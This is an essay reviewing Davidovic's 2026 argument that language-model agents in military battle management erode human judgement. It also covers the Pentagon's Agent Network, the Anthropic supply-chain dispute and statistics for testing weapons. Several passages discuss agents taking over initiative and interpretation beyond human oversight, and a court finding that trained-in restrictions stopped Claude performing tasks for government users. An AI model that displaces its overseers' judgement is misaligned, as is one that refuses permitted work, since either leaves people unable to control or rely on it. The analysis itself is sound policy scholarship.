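*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic 2026) starts from Lattice, a battle-management product of the American company Anduril. ("Kill chain" is a military term for the targeting process.) Lattice merges reports from drones, cameras, radars and surveillance towers into one picture for an operator, which engineers call data fusion. It can also recommend sending a drone for a closer look and pass orders to connected equipment. As Davidovic acknowledges, there is no public evidence that a language model runs Lattice, and her account describes what such software could become.

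Older fusion software follows a fixed sequence. Every sensor must report positions in the same coordinates and use the same labels. Engineers decide beforehand what will trigger an alert, such as a vehicle crossing a perimeter. If two sensors disagree, the software probably displays the reading with the highest confidence. A commander can't simply tell the software to look for something new during an operation. Developers could in theory train older kinds of machine-learning models on commanders' past choices, but Davidovic doubts that enough clean data exists.

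A language-model agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, and uses tools such as databases or a drone's camera to carry them out. It then compares the results with the goal and repeats the process if they fall short. It also stores a record of earlier steps, which affects later ones.

The model can also pass a description of the situation to the programs that do the detailed work. For example, a radar may measure a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour while a video tracker measures 38. If the description includes the fact that the task is to follow trucks off-road, a fusion program could treat these as two measurements of one vehicle, taken from different angles and with different delays. Older software might report two vehicles unless it had a rule for that particular pair of sensors.

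Software that can answer questions in plain English isn't necessarily an agent. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir advertises that MetaConstellation users can ask questions this way. If the software only answers, the analyst still decides what to do next, whereas an agent might go on to send a drone for more evidence. Davidovic criticizes agents that combine data or manage a battle in lethal operations, and that criticism doesn't necessarily apply to a language model that drafts a briefing.

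### Which truck holds the hostage?

In Davidovic's main example, a commander believes that a hostage is on one of several trucks and asks, in plain language, which one. Older software could not begin the search unless someone had programmed it to look for hostages. An agent could search all the footage, find that three cameras had picked up a little blue on one truck, match it to the hostage's clothing, and return a probability that the hostage is on that truck, with a reason.

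That probability depends on choices the commander may never see. Suppose the hostage is equally likely to be in any of ten trucks. A camera detects blue on the hostage's truck 80 per cent of the time and on any other truck 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because of a tarpaulin. All three cameras detect blue on truck 3 and on no other.

| How the agent treats the three cameras | Chance the hostage is on truck 3 | Chance the hostage is on one of the other nine |
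|---|---|---|
| As one piece of evidence, because they saw the same patch | 64% | 36% |
| As three independent pieces of evidence | 99.8% | 0.2% |

After one sighting, the odds favour truck 3 over any other given truck by (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2), or 16 to 1. After three independent sightings, the odds would be 16³, or 4,096 to 1. If the cameras all saw the same tarpaulin, only the 64 per cent figure is right. A commander who then attacked the other trucks would run a 36 per cent risk of killing the hostage, while her display showed 0.2 per cent.

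### The argument in four steps

Davidovic argues as follows:

1. Proposals for governing AI in war require context-appropriate human judgement and control.
2. Agents that combine data or manage a battle take over initiative, interpretation, the setting of sub-goals and the use of memory.
3. Where agents take these over, human judgement has too little effect on the outcome to serve the purposes for which people demand it.
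4. Some lethal uses of agents are therefore incompatible with the requirement.

She adds that if ethical use depends on such judgement, militaries cannot justify these uses for the foreseeable future. She does not argue here that agents make more mistakes than people.

### Whether the requirement covers data fusion

Davidovic bases the claim about governance proposals partly on the UN expert group's December 2025 draft, which concerns lethal autonomous weapons. An agent that prepares a list for an officer who approves every strike is a decision-support system, so the draft's requirement does not apply to it directly.

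In 2025, a global commission on responsible military AI, which grew out of the REAIM series of international summits, treated the whole lifecycle of an AI system as the proper subject of governance. It warned of "the potential erosion of human judgment in decisions around the use of force". Its report is guidance and does not bind states.

Davidovic is right that nearly everyone in these debates asks for some human judgement, though they disagree about what it involves. Her argument therefore challenges governments that endorse that principle more than it proves that an agent would break an existing rule.

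### What an agent takes over

The table gives Davidovic's examples of the four features, with the decisions that each could take away from people.

| Feature | Example | What people may no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The agent accepts a lower confidence level for a vehicle because tree shade altered the colour of a similar one last time | When the evidence is sufficient and when to consult a person |
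| Interpretation | A drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request suggests a different number; the agent treats the mismatch as significant | What conflicting reports mean |
| Setting of sub-goals | The agent divides "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into tasks and reorders them when a new radar track appears | Which task comes first |
| Memory | The agent raises the threat level of a quiet area because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush | Which past events are relevant |

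Davidovic describes this as a loss of two kinds of authority. Normative authority is the right and power to make morally and legally important choices. Epistemic authority, in her unusual use of the term, is the right and obligation to form the well-founded beliefs that those choices depend on.

Older software also takes some decisions away from its users. The Dunlin's operator, for example, can't set its recognition threshold. But an engineer chose that threshold, testers can examine it, and it stays the same from day to day. An agent with a memory, however, may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the operator, who then can't tell whether the agent used relevant information or made a mistake.

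How much an agent takes over also depends on its design. Davidovic argues that a language model will interpret even explicit rules about when to consult a person. This is true of rules in the model's instructions, but engineers can instead put a rule in ordinary code outside the model, so that a drone rejects any order without an officer's authorisation. Davidovic also recommends such components. They limit an agent's initiative much better than they limit its interpretation, because an authorisation check can't detect that the agent has misread a patrol report.

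### Whether human judgement still has enough effect

Davidovic sets a minimum standard that she considers modest. If someone asks why a unit hit one target and not another, human judgement should be a key part of the ordinary answer. She discusses three ways people might still meet this standard.

Developers and testers exercise judgement before a military uses the agent. Davidovic agrees that a person need not decide at every step, but thinks the connection between human judgement and the agent's actions can become too remote. When an agent revises its plan and draws on its own memory, it may produce a result that neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's explain. She calls where that limit lies one of the most important questions in the debate, but does not offer a way to measure it.

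She takes seriously the objection that people could also supervise the agent while it works, but argues that no human could follow so many decisions in real time. Another agent would have to do the monitoring, and the human would then be judging whether the agents performed as expected rather than judging the target. She has the same doubt about reviewing decisions afterwards, but her argument there is weaker, because investigators with several days could rerun the hostage search without one of the cameras and see how much the answer changed. That would be too late for the people on the trucks, but it could prevent another mistake.

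The most common defence is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic replies with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling a suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect, who is innocent. The officer's omission mainly explains the wrongful charge, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

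Commanders have always depended on human staff officers who interpret reports and leave most of them out. If that arrangement allows enough human judgement, one might think a language-model agent in the same role would too.

One reply is that the staff officer exercises human judgement. An investigator can ask him why he left out a report, and the army can retrain or punish him. If an agent leaves it out, there may be no one who made that choice. Copies of one agent in 40 headquarters may also all omit the same kind of report, whereas 40 staff officers will make different mistakes.

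This reply works better for some purposes than for others. Davidovic lists four reasons why people want human judgement: safety, responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability. A missing decision-maker is clearly a problem for responsibility. Safety depends on whether agents or staff officers overlook more civilians, and her argument includes no figures on that. If agents overlooked fewer, a government would have to choose between protecting civilians and keeping someone answerable for each mistake.

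Davidovic's standard also shifts between requiring human judgement to be "a key part" of the explanation and requiring it only to be a part. The commander's question about the hostage easily meets the weaker version, since nobody would have searched the trucks without it. Only the stronger version supports her conclusion, and that version is most convincing when the issue is why the agent picked truck 3 and not truck 7.

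Her conclusion therefore holds best for an agent that selects the evidence, does not show what it discarded, and serves an officer with no other source. It is weaker if the officer can open the rejected reports and has time to check them against separate intelligence. The conclusion could therefore be stronger for one agent than for another that does the same job.

### Why Davidovic does not propose a ban

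Despite this conclusion, Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. Companies already use agents for similar work, such as combining a bank customer's transactions, location and credit history to detect fraud. Defence firms use them to develop and test other software, and ministries are investing in them for war. She leaves open whether states should ban the agents in an ideal world.

States have banned blinding laser weapons even though lasers are widely used for other purposes, so the use of language-model agents in banking doesn't by itself show that armies would refuse to give them up. A ban on agents would be much harder to verify than the laser ban, however, because an outsider can't tell from a strike whether a language model assembled the evidence for it.

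She proposes four measures instead:

- Governments should stop treating human judgement as their central safeguard where it cannot be effective.
- Developers should find new ways to test agents, including together with the people who will use them.
- Militaries should require stronger oversight mechanisms, such as checks on what an agent would have done with different inputs, and parts of the control software that no language model interprets.
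- Where human judgement remains part of the solution, policies should limit how far removed it can be from the outcome, depending on why it is wanted.

The first measure could backfire. Davidovic wants governments to stop hiding behind a signature that means little, but a ministry could accept that human approval is "window-dressing" and drop it without building the replacement safeguards. It would be safer to introduce those safeguards before relaxing any requirement for approval.

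### What the Pentagon has ordered

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic also cites a $100 million prize that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a few days later for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

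Hegseth's memo puts speed first, saying the military should be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly board can waive non-statutory requirements, and the memo lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth also wanted models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

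MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June and that its initial uses include predictive targeting. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". They say the network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

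This closely resembles the arrangement Davidovic criticises, in which software shapes the options and a person approves one. The announcement includes a promise of rigorous testing but no results, so it documents the Pentagon's intentions but not how well the agents work.

### Language models in the war with Iran

By 20 March 2026 the United States had carried out thousands of strikes on Iran in three weeks, and Maven was its military's primary AI system, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Maven analyses data from satellites, drones and other sources to identify possible targets. Reuters also reported that Maven uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Palantir, which makes Maven, says its software does not make lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets.

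A week later the Pentagon was still using Claude "in support of its bombing campaign in Iran", according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites an Al Jazeera report that Claude was used earlier, in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

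These reports make it likely that a language model supported operations in Iran, but none establishes what Claude contributed to any particular strike. It could have summarised documents, answered analysts' questions or helped to rank targets, and these uses would differ greatly in their effect on who was killed. The reports also don't describe an agent that redirected sensors or chose its own evidence. Davidovic cites press coverage of an American strike on an Iranian school, after which Democrats asked the Pentagon about the role of AI. Their question was reasonable, but it doesn't show that a language model was involved.

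Maven has since spread to more than 100,000 personnel, a Pentagon official said in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That figure doesn't show how many of them use a language model, or for what.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two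 courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that they were "illegal and baseless" and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports.

A federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the designation under the other statute on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so officials could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the court found that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from performing tasks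 for government users. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to penalise an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). As of late November, then, the Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defence work.

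The two sides describe the restrictions differently. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He added that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". If he is right about the terms, they would rule out much of what Davidovic describes. If the contract excluded only surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, it would have allowed an agent to prepare targets for an officer's approval.

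OpenAI, a rival supplier, says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepts some restrictions despite its demand for "any lawful use". But this restriction may not cover an agent that ranks targets for a person to approve, because such an agent doesn't obviously "direct" a weapon.

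### How much power a supplier has

A supplier can influence military decisions without giving any orders. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe five ways:

- It can restrict uses through its terms or the model's training.
- It can change the model's behaviour with an update.
- It can withdraw the service or threaten to.
- It can withhold information needed to investigate a failure.
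- Its customers can gradually adapt their own procedures to what the product allows.

Wei and Shu want states to own the software that assigns tasks to models, enforces limits, keeps records and requires approval. Militaries could then replace one company's model with another's. The proposal is conceptual, and they keep their design's internal methods secret. Replaceable models would make a military less dependent on a supplier, but they wouldn't resolve Davidovic's objection. If state-owned software used a language model to interpret orders, it would displace human judgement just as much as a company's product would. A replacement model might also interpret the same order differently, in which case earlier tests would no longer apply.

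Poland's purchase of Maven in November shows that a buyer's control can be incomplete. Poland's defence minister said the country would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that this doesn't settle who updates the software, or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave the five-year deal.

The Anthropic dispute also shows the limits of a supplier's power. Anthropic could refuse terms, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from turning to a competitor. Lin found that the company had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, so it probably couldn't check for itself whether users respected its contract. Restrictions trained into a model don't need such access, but they may block a lawful and urgent task if the model misclassifies the request. Commanders would need to know about these restrictions before an operation,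 just as they need to know where the Dunlin fails.

Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that companies can't commit to safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A law could set the same limits for every supplier. Senator Elissa Slotkin has introduced a bill that would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, according to a report in The Hill relayed by SoylentNews. But a language-model agent could still select which evidence reaches the officer who gives that authorisation.

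## What testing can and cannot show

The Pentagon promised rigorous testing when it launched Agent Network. Testing is the main way for a military to learn how often a weapon fails before using it in war. How much testers can conclude from the results depends mostly on how many trials they run and how closely those trials resemble combat.

Engineers call the whole process TEVV, short for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. In testing, people run a system and record what happens. In evaluation, they judge what the results mean for a decision, such as whether to field the weapon. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification suits the purpose. Regan and Davidovic acknowledge in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* that the steps overlap and that writers use the terms differently.

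A weapon can pass verification but fail validation. For example, the loose threshold on the Dunlin, the hypothetical loitering munition, meets the contract but can make the weapon more likely to hit a harmless lorry than a rocket launcher.

Militaries also distinguish developmental from operational testing. According to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, developmental testing helps engineers with the design and checks it against the contract, while operational testing focuses on tactics and operating concepts.

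### Four levels of test

Regan and Davidovic take four levels of testing from the US Joint AI Center, which later became part of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The same four appear in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024). The table applies them to the Dunlin and to Tally, the software that ranks places to search.

| Level | What testers examine | A failure it can reveal | A failure it can miss |
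|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The recogniser alone, on labelled images | It mistakes crane lorries for launchers | Vibration in flight blurs the camera's picture |
| Human-machine | People using the displays and controls | Officers do not notice that an image is 25 minutes old | Tally and the Dunlin use different map coordinates |
| Systems integration | All the parts, connected | An order to call off an attack is lost when the radio link drops | A tired crew ignores a warning that works |
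| Operational | Ordinary crews on realistic missions against an opposing force | Crews launch too late because the launchers keep moving | An error that occurs once in 500 missions |

Algorithm tests are quick, since a computer can work through 10,000 images overnight. The Pentagon has also built more shared tools for this level of testing than for any other. CDAO's common software for testers covers only this level and began with programs that classify images or find objects in them. The office listed a lack of tools for testing under realistic operating conditions among its main problems. High scores on images may also mean little in the field. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance and wants testers to keep revising those measures.

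Human-machine tests examine what people do with a system's output. In *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*, Pinelis (2021) says users need to understand the situation, decide where and how to use the system, and get it to do what they intend. Pinelis, who led testing at the Joint AI Center, lists both too little trust and too much trust as possible failures.

The goal is calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a system as much as its performance in that context warrants. Suppose Tally judges 95 of 100 places correctly over farmland but only 60 of 100 near towns. An officer who accepts nearly every recommendation in both areas relies on Tally about the right amount over farmland and far too much near towns. Testers who reported only her average across both areas would miss this difference.

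Regan and Davidovic also want trust to rest on confidence that a weapon will act consistently with values such as sparing civilians. They take this idea from Heather Roff and David Danks, who observe that we trust other people in new situations because we know what they care about. No test can supply that kind of knowledge about software. In practice, testing for values means testing particular rules in particular conditions. Testers can establish that the Dunlin rejects search boxes over mapped villages, but not that it would spare an unmapped refugee camp.

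Testers use systems integration tests to look for faults that appear when parts that work alone are combined. Pinelis lists functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security as things to check. These tests could also reveal that Tally and the Dunlin share a recogniser and make the same mistakes.

Operational tests examine all the parts of a system together, but they need crews, airspace and an opposing force, so testers can run only a few. Pinelis favoured smaller, more frequent tests leading up to the main one, in varied settings and against varied threats. This covers more conditions, although the total number of trials remains small.

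### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose testers fly the Dunlin 300 times with a dummy warhead and it never selects the wrong vehicle. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a weapon that rarely fails will often, by chance, complete 300 flights without an error.

If the chance of failure on each flight is *p*, the chance of *n* clean flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

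(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. For 300 clean flights, the limit is 3/300, or 1 per cent.

This means if the true failure rate were above 1 per cent, fewer than 5 in 100 such test programmes would finish without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 1 per cent, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the tests.

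| Trials | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The most realistic tests therefore put the weakest limits on the failure rate. Thirty perfect operational missions are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent, or about 95 wrong attacks in 1,000 launches. Ten thousand images without an error would lower the limit to 0.03 per cent, but that limit applies to errors on images, not to wrong attacks in operational missions.

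Even these limits hold only under certain assumptions:

- The trials are independent, so one result does not help to predict the next.
- The trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which units will use the weapon.
- The weapon does not change afterwards.
- Testers notice every failure and count every trial.

None of these assumptions holds in war, and the effect on the numbers can be large. For example, the trials may not be independent. If the 300 flights covered only ten fields, with the same lorries parked in each field throughout, testers may have run only ten trials and repeated each one 30 times. Ten trials without an error give an upper limit of 26 per cent. Flights in combat also lack independence when a unit sends 20 Dunlins to one building site, because a recogniser that mistakes a crane lorry on the first flight will probably do so again on the others.

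The test flights also may not represent wartime flights. Suppose a tenth of wartime flights take place over snow, where nobody has tested the Dunlin. The 300 clean summer flights put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate for the other nine-tenths, but give no evidence about flights over snow. In the worst case, every flight over snow fails, and the upper limit for all wartime flights is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11 per cent. Another 3,000 flights over farmland would hardly reduce that limit, but 300 clean flights over snow would bring it back to 1 per cent.

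Counting only the last test programme can make the evidence for a weapon's reliability look much stronger than it is. A version with a true failure rate of 1 per cent per flight has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 flights without a failure. If a manufacturer submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent, but an official who sees only the successful report would not know about the other attempts.

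Finally, testers on a range can inspect the vehicle the Dunlin selected, while analysts in a war may have only a video of burning wreckage. If nobody could have recognised failures in combat, a combat record with no reported failures is weaker evidence than a test record with none.

### When most of the flags are wrong

A recogniser's reliability also depends on how rare its targets are. Suppose it finds 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects. The table compares a test set with equal numbers of launchers and other objects with an area where 100 of 10,000 objects are launchers.

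| | 100 launchers and 100 other objects | 100 launchers and 9,900 other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Other objects flagged | 2 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 32% |

The recogniser has the same error rates in both columns, but the second has so many other objects that the 2 per cent it wrongly flags outnumber the launchers by almost two to one. An officer who needed ten minutes to check each flag would need about 49 hours to check all 293.

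Testers call the share of real targets that the software finds "recall" and the share of its flags that are right "precision". Recall can stay the same from place to place while precision collapses. If *b* is the share of objects that are targets, *r* is recall and *f* is the rate of false flags, then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Accuracy, the share of all objects that the software classifies correctly, can be even more misleading. In the second column, the recogniser's accuracy is about 98 per cent, but software that never flagged anything would be useless and still have an accuracy of about 99 per cent.

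To reach 98 per cent precision in that landscape, the recogniser could wrongly flag only about 2 of the 9,900 other objects, one-hundredth of its present rate. To show a rate that low, testers would have to run it on about 15,000 independent non-target objects without one false flag. A ministry should therefore ask for the false-flag rate, measured on a test set with enough harmless vehicles, and an estimate of how rare targets are where the unit will fight.

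### From the test range to the battlefield

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those a system was trained or tested for. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that even a model trained on images of many climates can get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing if engineers keep adjusting it to do well in trials in temperate Europe.

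This limits what testers can infer from one condition about another. An engine that starts at −10°C and at 30°C will very probably start at 10°C, but a recogniser that works in full sun and in heavy rain might still fail in mist, because it can depend on image features that a person would ignore. The operational envelope should therefore be limited mostly to conditions that testers have tried, even when other conditions seem similar.

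Simulation can add test conditions cheaply and may be the only safe way to rehearse some dangerous ones. But a simulated snowfield contains only the features of snow that its designers thought to include. BABL AI and the Stockdale Center argue that simulated data will often be inadequate when the risks are especially high, and they prefer data from real conditions. Perry World House adds that civilians come and go on a battlefield in ways that no data set fully captures.

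Opacity makes brittleness harder to predict. A modern recogniser stores what it has learned in millions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules, so testers cannot tell from a right answer whether the recogniser reached it for a good reason. If every launcher in the training images casts a long shadow, the Dunlin may have learned to rely on the shadow. It would then pass every test on a sunny day but miss launchers under cloud. Testers can look for such shortcuts by editing the shadow out of an image, or by using tools that highlight the parts that affected the result. These methods can reveal only shortcuts that appear in the images testers examine.

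A weapon can fail more often in war than in tests because tests measure how often it fails across a range of conditions, while an enemy will look for the worst condition and repeat it. Suppose the Dunlin misses launchers in 1 per cent of test settings. If the enemy discovers what those settings have in common and always parks launchers that way, the failure rate in war could approach 100 per cent. The enemy can also use decoys to exploit false flags. Testers can ask a separate team to try to deceive the weapon, but if the team fails, that shows only that it did not find a way with the time and methods it had.

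A test result applies only to the version tested, so a software update can make it out of date. A retrained recogniser may stop confusing targets with crane lorries but start confusing them with fire engines. Even retraining a model on the same data, or compressing it to fit a smaller computer, can change how it behaves, and these changes are easy to overlook.

If the Dunlin received an update every month and each version needed 300 clean flights, testers would have to fly it 3,600 times a year. That may be feasible for a cheap drone that lands after each trial. Testers could also run the old and new versions on the same recorded flights and examine every case where the outputs differ. This is quick and catches many new errors, but only in situations already recorded.

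### Practices with measured support

The best-supported practice is to test software on data that its developers have never seen. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. Snow, smoke and enemy deception did not cause this drop, so image-recognition software could lose considerably more accuracy when it moves from a test range to a war.

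Keeping test data secret takes discipline, because every look at the results helps developers tune the next version. CDAO warns testers that they will almost certainly divide their data wrongly at first and should save some for later. For the Dunlin, a separate team could hold back flights over ten areas and use those from only two areas to test each new version.

There is also good evidence that results depend on who uses the software. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists coped much better than inexperienced ones when the suggestions were wrong, and testing the software alone could not have revealed that gap. A trial of Tally with engineers who know its faults would likewise poorly predict what a newly trained officer would do.

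Regan and Davidovic want to use such trials to decide what training operators need and how to certify them. A ministry might require officers to catch nine of ten planted errors before working with Tally in war. Experiments support measuring what people do, but nobody seems to have measured whether certifying operators this way leads to fewer mistaken attacks.

### Practices that rest on expert judgement

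Engineers and ethicists recommend several other practices for good reasons, but without trials in which units that followed them made fewer mistakes.

Testers can compare the weapon with alternatives that do not use AI. A recogniser that makes errors in 4 per cent of missions may be better or worse than a crew with binoculars and a drone. Small differences take many trials to detect. Suppose crews attack the wrong vehicle in 6 per cent of missions without the Dunlin and in 4 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need almost 1,900 missions of each kind. They would also have to give both groups the same targets, time and intelligence. Large differences need far fewer trials, so a comparison can still show that a weapon is much worse than the people it replaces.

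Testing weapons from design to retirement has wide support, because faults are usually cheaper to correct before a design is final and some appear only after a weapon is fielded. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, compared Pentagon test policies with leading practices in product development, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting feedback from users throughout. GAO found that the policies did not fully match these practices and made 13 recommendations, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Practices that help companies develop products may well help with weapons, although a ministry finds out what a Dunlin hit much more slowly than a company hears customers' complaints.

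Regan and Davidovic borrow two further ideas from a 2021 report by Heather Wojton and colleagues. In graded autonomy, a military gradually lets a weapon perform riskier tasks without supervision, as a hospital does with a trainee doctor. In limited fielding, the military certifies only some of the weapon's functions and keeps testing the others.

With graded autonomy, the Dunlin might begin with shadow testing, in which it attacks nothing, then attack only targets an operator has confirmed, and later attack alone on open ground. At the second stage, the unit must record what the Dunlin selected before the operator stepped in. If the Dunlin picked 20 crane lorries in 300 flights and the operator refused them all, the unit would have attacked no crane lorries, but the weapon would still be far from ready to work alone.

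The comparison with trainee doctors is only partly convincing. A doctor who has handled 50 routine operations well has probably learned something that helps with an unusual one, but a recogniser that has done well on 50 summer flights may have learned nothing useful about snow. Each step therefore needs evidence from the conditions it would add.

Limited fielding avoids some of this difficulty because it involves no claim about untested functions. It works best when software enforces the limit, for instance by blocking night launches of the Dunlin, since a commander under attack may ignore a line in a manual. Both practices give units something useful early, but if the remaining tests take place in combat, civilians bear part of the risk.

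Rules on when to retest a system should cover new uses and new environments as well as new software. A new use can matter as much as new software, even if no code has changed. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and Perry World House reports that operators later adapted it for targeting through their own experiments. A new environment is the hardest trigger to define. BABL AI and the Stockdale Center point out that a recognition system may work well in one region and badly in another for reasons nobody anticipated, so a list of expected changes will be incomplete.

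Units can partly fill the gap that testing leaves by watching for drift, a growing difference between the data a system receives and the data it was built on. If the Dunlin's scores for ordinary lorries start to rise in October, the cause may be bare trees or mud, and the unit can stop launching the Dunlin until testers have investigated. This monitoring would probably miss a good decoy, because the decoy would produce data similar to what the recogniser was built on.

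A safety case brings the evidence together. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For the Dunlin, the main claim might be that it poses an acceptable risk to civilians over open farmland in summer daylight. That would depend on further claims, such as these:

- The recogniser wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 5,000 other vehicles.
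- The software rejects any search box that overlaps a village.
- Operators can call off an attack until five seconds before impact.
- Units have the same version that testers approved.

Writing the argument down exposes its gaps. If nobody can produce evidence for the last claim, the flight tests do not support fielding, however good they are. Pinelis listed assurance cases, a broader form of the same method, among the tools that American and British defence bodies were developing in 2021.

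But the reliability of a safety case depends on the people who try to find fault with it. The British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because they assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Someone with no stake in a weapon programme should therefore review its safety case and have the power to reject it.

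Testers will always miss some faults, so they should also examine what happens when the weapon fails. Pinelis wanted failures to be "graceful", meaning that they do little harm. Testers can cover the Dunlin's camera or cut its radio link and see whether it climbs away and comes down in an empty area. They can learn that a camera failure sends the Dunlin into the nearest road even if they don't know how often the camera will fail in war.

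### American test guidance

The most detailed official US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and adopts many of the practices above.

Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see and that includes unfamiliar examples. They must evaluate the AI together with the rest of the system and its users, including whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. Live-fire tests must include attempts to deceive the AI or corrupt its data. After fielding, programme managers need criteria for retesting, and testers must help ensure that drift is detected in time and that the system can return to an earlier version.

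The manual sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of trials. That is defensible, since a weapon that intercepts missiles at sea and one that searches for lorries near villages need different standards. It also lets a programme follow every procedure and still field a weapon based on evidence from 30 missions, if the responsible officials accept the risk.

A larger gap is that the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Pentagon intends to extend the manual once test procedures for these methods mature. Until then, it does not cover language-model agents of the kind Davidovic criticises, although the Pentagon has made agents for battle management a priority. In CDAO's experience, generative AI makes it even more important to test people and software as a unit.

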